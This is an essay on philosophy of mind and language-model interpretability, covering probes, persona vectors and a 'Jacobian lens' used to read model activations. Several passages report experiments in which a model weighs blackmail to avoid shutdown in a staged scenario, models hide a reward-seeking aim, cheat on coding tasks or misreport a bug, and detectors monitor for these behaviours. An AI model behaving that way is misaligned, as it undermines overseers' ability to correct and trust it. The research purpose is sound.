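Daniel Dennett proposed a more general criterion in "Real Patterns" (1991). He held that a pattern in data is real if the data can be described more briefly than by listing every item, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. A picture of a million alternating black and white squares contains a real pattern because one sentence can replace a list of a million entries.

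This deals with Putnam's rock. To match the rock to 1,000 steps of the lamp, we need a list that labels each of the rock's 1,000 states "off" or "on". That list is no shorter than the sequence of lamp states we get from it. For the real lamp, we need only the rule about the button and a record of the presses.

The criterion also suggests counting the length of the alignment map as part of the explanation. The map in the proof by Sutter and colleagues has an entry for every case, so it compresses nothing. An eight-layer map that has learned a task for a random network is also long, and what the map itself computes should not count as evidence for the algorithm it finds in that network.

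The data determine whether a short description exists in a given language. Switching between general-purpose programming languages changes the length of the shortest description by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between them. That amount is negligible when the description covers a language model's behaviour on millions of texts. But Méloux and colleagues' network performs a task with only four possible inputs, so the amount may exceed the length of the whole description, and compression cannot settle which of the network's 45,543 interpretations is correct.

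Researchers must also decide which data to compress. Networks A and B follow the same pattern if the data include only their answers, but different patterns if the data also include the results of changing hidden units. Dennett accepted that two people could find different real patterns in the same data, each with its own exceptions, and he denied that there had to be a further fact about who was right. A rougher description may suit someone who wants quick predictions, while someone who plans to edit the network may need a longer one with fewer exceptions.

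## Explaining language models by what they represent

Engineers describe large language models as knowing things, making plans and trying to deceive, even though they can read every weight. These descriptions may only be convenient, or they may capture regularities in a model's behaviour that nobody can state in other terms. The answer affects what someone inspecting a model should look for and how much they can conclude from finding it.

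### From concepts to beliefs and goals

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) proposes explaining models by their propositional attitudes. These are attitudes, such as believing, wanting or supposing, to a proposition, which is what a sentence states, such as that the Golden Gate Bridge is large. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a model, it may represent an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to, so researchers need to know the proposition as well as the concepts. They also need to know the attitude, because a model that believes a war has started is very different from one that aims to start a war.

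Chalmers's long-term goal is a "thought log", a running list of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, then a judgement, with 80 per cent confidence, that moving the queen to a certain square will win, and the goal of moving it there. A complete log may be impossible, since anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. Chalmers therefore suggests logging only the attitudes active at a given moment. In a neural network, these would be in the activations, while lasting beliefs, such as that Paris is the capital of France, would be in the weights.

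Existing methods identify concepts more readily than propositions or attitudes. Sparse autoencoders produce an open-ended list of features, such as one in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. But such a list does not show how the features combine into a proposition, or whether the model believes that proposition or wants it to be true. Some features may not be concepts. Chalmers points out that a model can flatter its user without having a concept of flattery, so a feature that is active during flattery may mark only the behaviour.

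Researchers train separate classifiers, called probes, to read information from a model's activations. Probes can read whole propositions, but usually one at a time, and only where the researchers already know the right answers. In 2024, Feng and colleagues trained one probe to find names, another to find countries and a third to detect which name goes with which country, so that together they could read from the activations, for example, that Greg lives in Italy. Chains of thought, the reasoning that some models write out before answering, already consist of sentences and sometimes include goals, but they are often false accounts of how the model reached its answer.

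Chalmers accepts that an explanation in terms of algorithms will often predict a model's behaviour better than one in terms of what the model represents. But he argues that it would not tell us why the model acted as it did, and that it might miss generalisations, which is Pylyshyn's complaint about neurophysiology. To avoid disputes about whether models have minds, he allows "generalised" attitudes that don't require a mind. Even a thermostat has these, since it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. This makes it easier to say that a language model has goals, but less informative, so we need stricter conditions for the cases that matter.

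### When a state counts as a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives four conditions for calling an internal state of a language model a belief. A state can meet each condition to varying degrees.

- **Accuracy:** on questions that the model should be able to answer, the state mostly marks true sentences as true.
- **Coherence:** the state treats rephrasings alike and respects logic, so that it does not mark both a sentence and its negation as true.
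- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading the state works for different subjects, such as geography and arithmetic.
- **Use:** the state helps to determine what the model writes.

A probe can accurately separate true sentences from false ones without detecting truth, because other properties coincide with truth on any practical set of test sentences. For example, most sentences we know to be true are also easy to check online, so a probe may detect how easy a sentence is to check. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that distinguished true sentences from false ones very well, but their sentences contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. Retraining the probes on other negated sentences did not solve the problem.

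*Representation in large language models* (2025) summarises three conditions that the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed for representation in general. A pattern of activations must carry information about something, and the system must use that information to perform its task. Harding also requires that the pattern be able to misrepresent, so that we can explain failures as well as successes. The paper rejects this third condition, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own.

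A probing study by Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) satisfies most of these conditions. They trained a network on the moves of Othello, a board game in which players place black and white discs on a grid. They then trained probes to read from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) uses the study to show how probes can test theories on which representing something means carrying information about it. The probes succeeded, so the activations carry information about the board. When the researchers changed the activations so that a black disc on a certain square read as white, the network produced moves that suited the altered board. This is evidence that the network uses the information. It also shows how the network could misrepresent a board, although here the researchers caused the error.

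The network's states meet two of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions, since they are accurate and the network uses them. Coherence is harder to judge because the probe assigns only one colour to each square, so it cannot show whether the network represents a square as both black and white. The study also has no counterpart to negated sentences, and it does not test uniformity because it covers only one subject. The network therefore has something like beliefs about the board, but only in a limited sense.

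Even a successful probe may describe the content in the wrong terms. Neel Nanda and two colleagues later found that the network encodes each disc more simply as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. A disc that stays black therefore switches between "mine" and "yours" every turn.

### Directions for character traits

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method for finding directions in activation space that correspond to character traits, which they called persona vectors. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language, for example that a sycophantic assistant tells users what they want to hear. An automatic procedure uses the description to produce one group of responses that show the trait and another group that do not. The persona vector is the difference between the average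 activations of the two groups:

v = (average with the trait) − (average without it)

In an invented example with two neurons, the averages might be (4, 1) for sycophantic responses and (1, 1) for candid ones, so their difference is v = (3, 0). Researchers monitor a model by measuring how far its activations lie in this direction, and change its behaviour by replacing the activation h with h + αv. A negative α suppresses the trait, which may help when further training has accidentally made a model more sycophantic. Other researchers used the same procedure to extract ten vectors, one for each end of the five dimensions in a standard model of personality, and reported that they could combine traits by adding and subtracting vectors.

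The further a model's activations lie in this direction, the more sycophantic it will be, whatever the user is asking about. The method supports this generalisation, which is missing from a list of weights. Someone with only the weights would have no reason to single out this direction from countless others. Researchers find it by sorting responses by what they say to the user, much as experimenters sorted the cells of mice by which chamber the mice were in. But once researchers have the vector, it is a property of the activations, so a reductionist can add it to the low-level vocabulary for that model.

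The generalisation is also about a trait, not about what the model represents. A persona vector for sycophancy could reflect a goal of pleasing the user, a belief that the user is usually right, or a habit that involves neither, and we cannot tell which from the vector alone. These possibilities predict different behaviour. If the user asks for harsh criticism, for instance, a model that aims to please might become harsh, while one with a habit of praising would keep praising.

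### Words that a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied what models represent more directly. They looked for activations that make a model ready to say a particular word at some point, even if it never does. For each layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5, they calculated how small changes in the activations would affect the final layer, at the current word and at later ones, and averaged the results over a thousand texts. This gives a matrix J for the layer. The model's own last step, which converts the final layer into scores for words, is another matrix, W. Apart from some rescaling, the scores for an activation h are

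scores = W J h

Each word in the vocabulary therefore has its own direction, and the words with the highest scores give a reading of the activation. Gurnee and colleagues call the method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for this kind of matrix.

One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the lens showed "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the activations and left everything else unchanged. The model answered 6 instead of 8. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

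These directions account for only a small part of a model's activations, but that part has a disproportionate effect. Gurnee and colleagues used another method to find the model's full representation of various concepts. They split each representation into a part made up of lens directions and a remainder, and swapped each part separately.

| Task | Success when swapping the lens part | Success when swapping the remainder |
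|---|---|---|
| Name a sport, country or other item the model has "thought of" | 59% | 5% |
| Answer a question with an unstated intermediate step | 61% | 28% |

In the first task, the lens part accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of the variation in the representation. In the second, holding the relevant lens directions fixed reduced the remainder's success rate to 6 per cent, so most of the remainder's effect passed through those directions.

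The best evidence for a generalisation about content comes from an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues replaced the direction for "France" with the one for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, main language and continent. Each answer changed to the one for China. If we know that the direction stands for a country, we can predict all these changes and the answers to untested questions. We could calculate each answer from the weights, but that would not group the answers together. The researchers could still calculate the direction from the weights and a sample of ordinary text, which is consistent with Patricia Churchland's reply to Pylyshyn.

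The generalisation is far from exact. With countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps put the expected answer first. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. Most failures occurred where the original concept was only weakly present in the lens.

Knowing the content of a representation is also not always enough to predict what a swap will do. Asked to name a famous author who wrote in the language of a Spanish passage, the model answered Gabriel García Márquez, but a swap from "Spanish" to "French" changed the answer to Victor Hugo. The same swap had no effect when the task was to continue the passage, which the model still did in fluent Spanish. The model must therefore represent the passage's language in more than one form, and different tasks use different forms.

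The study also illustrates Chalmers's worry about concepts without attitudes. In a staged scenario, Sonnet 4.5 read emails showing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that day. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed "leverage", "threatening", "murder" and "solution". Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was considering coercion, but a list of words can't show whether it was planning blackmail or only recognizing that blackmail was possible. In 180 runs of such scenarios, it never attempted blackmail.

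The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed these and related directions, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. This result is closer to evidence of a belief, because a state representing the scenario as artificial affected what the model did. But that state was only one influence, since the model still refused in the great majority of runs.

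### Whether to start from the top or the bottom

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that years of mechanistic interpretability research have failed to explain how AI systems behave because the approach rests on a mistaken assumption. They favor working from the top down, starting with representations spread over many neurons, over building up an explanation from small mechanisms.

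This is mainly about what people can find out and understand, although it sounds like Fodor's case against reduction. A high-level description could follow from the weights even if the derivation were too long for anyone to read. The top-down approach also involves looking for directions in activations, as does the method for persona vectors. If a direction reliably matched honesty in one model, that would be a local bridge law of the kind Kim proposed, so the success of top-down research could support a modest form of reduction.

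Nanda, who led the study that explained how a network adds numbers modulo 113, has also lost confidence in complete explanations. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), his team at Google DeepMind reports that it has moved away from ambitious reverse engineering. It now chooses problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe and measures progress on proxy tasks, which are tests that researchers can run on today's models. The team advises starting with simple methods, such as prompting a model or reading its chain of thought, and designing new ones only when these fail. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites research on Claude's awareness of being tested, in which adding a direction to the activations worked better than more complex methods. This approach doesn't require a view about reduction, since someone can believe that all of a model's behaviour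 follows from its weights and still prefer simpler methods.

Others still hope for more. In an April 2025 essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, looked forward to something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. He also argues that interpretability can help scientists understand the patterns that models find in DNA and proteins. Controlling a model without being able to explain it would not give them that understanding. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) answers dismissive critics and reports a rapidly growing number of successes.

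*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post, objects that if researchers judge interpretability by whether it beats simpler methods at a task, they will keep whatever work passes that test, whether or not it produces understanding. A comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be useful. These are fair warnings about judging research too early, but they do not show that full reverse engineering will succeed on large models. Full reverse engineering would require more than reduction in principle, because people would have to be able to follow the derivation.

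### Whether a finding carries over to the next model

An inspector who finds a direction for deception in one model cannot look for the same list of numbers in the next, because the numbers depend even on the order of the neurons. The procedure for finding the direction carries over much better. The inspector can use the same description of a trait to extract a persona vector from the new model, or calculate a new Jacobian lens and look up the same words. In practice, inspectors reuse a description of the content to look for, as Pylyshyn would expect.

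Gurnee and colleagues' results on four models show that explaining language models by what they represent can work, but has limits. When they removed the strongest lens directions while models described their own experience, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 wrote in a more detached and mechanical way. Haiku 4.5 became incoherent before showing any such change. These models all come from one company, which may make them more alike than models from different developers. Sun and Toneva found that GPT-2 and Pythia seem to use different mechanisms for the same task.

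Even further training of a single model can change where its representations appear. Gurnee and colleagues tested a model before and after it was trained to be an assistant, using a message from a user who had taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and whose pain had gone. After the training, the lens showed "unsafe" and "dangerous" while the model was still reading the message. At the same point in the earlier version, it showed only words like "pain" and "feels". An inspector who had learned where to look from the earlier version might have ignored the user's message and missed the signs that the later version represented the danger.

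### Whether a detector can rest on a low-level signature

Two of Gurnee and colleagues' experiments support the idea that a trait can be detected from activations alone. They tested a model that other researchers had trained to please certain automatic graders and to hide this aim from users. The lens consistently showed "reward" or "bias" at the start of the model's answers, even on prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?". It showed neither word on any prompt for a comparison model without the hidden aim.

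The second experiment used a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. The researchers ran four versions of it on 40 ordinary coding prompts and counted how often the lens showed words like "fake" and "secretly". These words almost never appeared for an untampered version but appeared often for the other three. One of those three had read documents about ways to cheat but had not yet had the training in which the model learned to cheat. The signal could therefore be an early warning, or the lens may respond to knowledge about cheating as well as to a disposition to cheat. The lens also showed nothing on prompts unrelated to coding, where the model did not misbehave, so testing only those prompts would have revealed no problem.

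In both experiments, the researchers already knew what was wrong with the model and which words would be relevant. A detector has to work on unknown faults, including those whose key concept cannot be expressed in a single word. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that a model might carry out a practised habit without using the lens directions, as happened when it continued a Spanish passage.

Another of their experiments suggests how much of a trait such directions may account for. They trained Haiku 4.5 to write about ethical principles whenever someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect, then tested it without interruptions. On a test of whether it would admit that an earlier bug report was a fabrication, its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, and words like "honestly" became more prominent in the lens. Removing the directions for these words raised the score to 0.22, so they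 accounted for most of the improvement. On a test of deceptive role-play, the score fell from 0.38 to 0.05, but removing the directions raised it only to 0.23, so a detector based on those words would have missed much of the change.

### What weights alone can certify

Researchers can prove a claim about a small network's behaviour from its weights by checking every input, as Geiger and colleagues did with shapes. This is infeasible for a language model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words or word fragments allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of length ten. A mathematical argument might cover many inputs at once, but it would need an exact description, and our descriptions of large models are approximate. In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda says he sees no realistic way to understand models well enough for the "robust guarantees" that some people want. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed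 him in July 2025, suggests that detecting 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time would still be useful alongside other safeguards. That is a reasonable standard for a monitor, which can flag conversations for people to check, but much too low for certifying that a model never plans to deceive.

If what a state represents depends partly on its surroundings, as Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment suggests, then a model's weights alone do not determine what it believes. Chalmers proposes that researchers inspecting a model could either include facts about its environment or limit themselves to narrow content, which duplicates share even in different surroundings. For many purposes, it is enough to describe a belief about water as a belief about "the clear liquid around here".

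Narrow content is less helpful when the consequences matter. Suppose two identical copies of a model output the word "open". The first copy's output opens a valve in a chemical plant, while the second's changes a number in a training simulation. An inspector with only the weights could establish that both copies output "open" under certain conditions. To certify that neither will release toxic gas, the inspector would also have to know what each copy is connected to.
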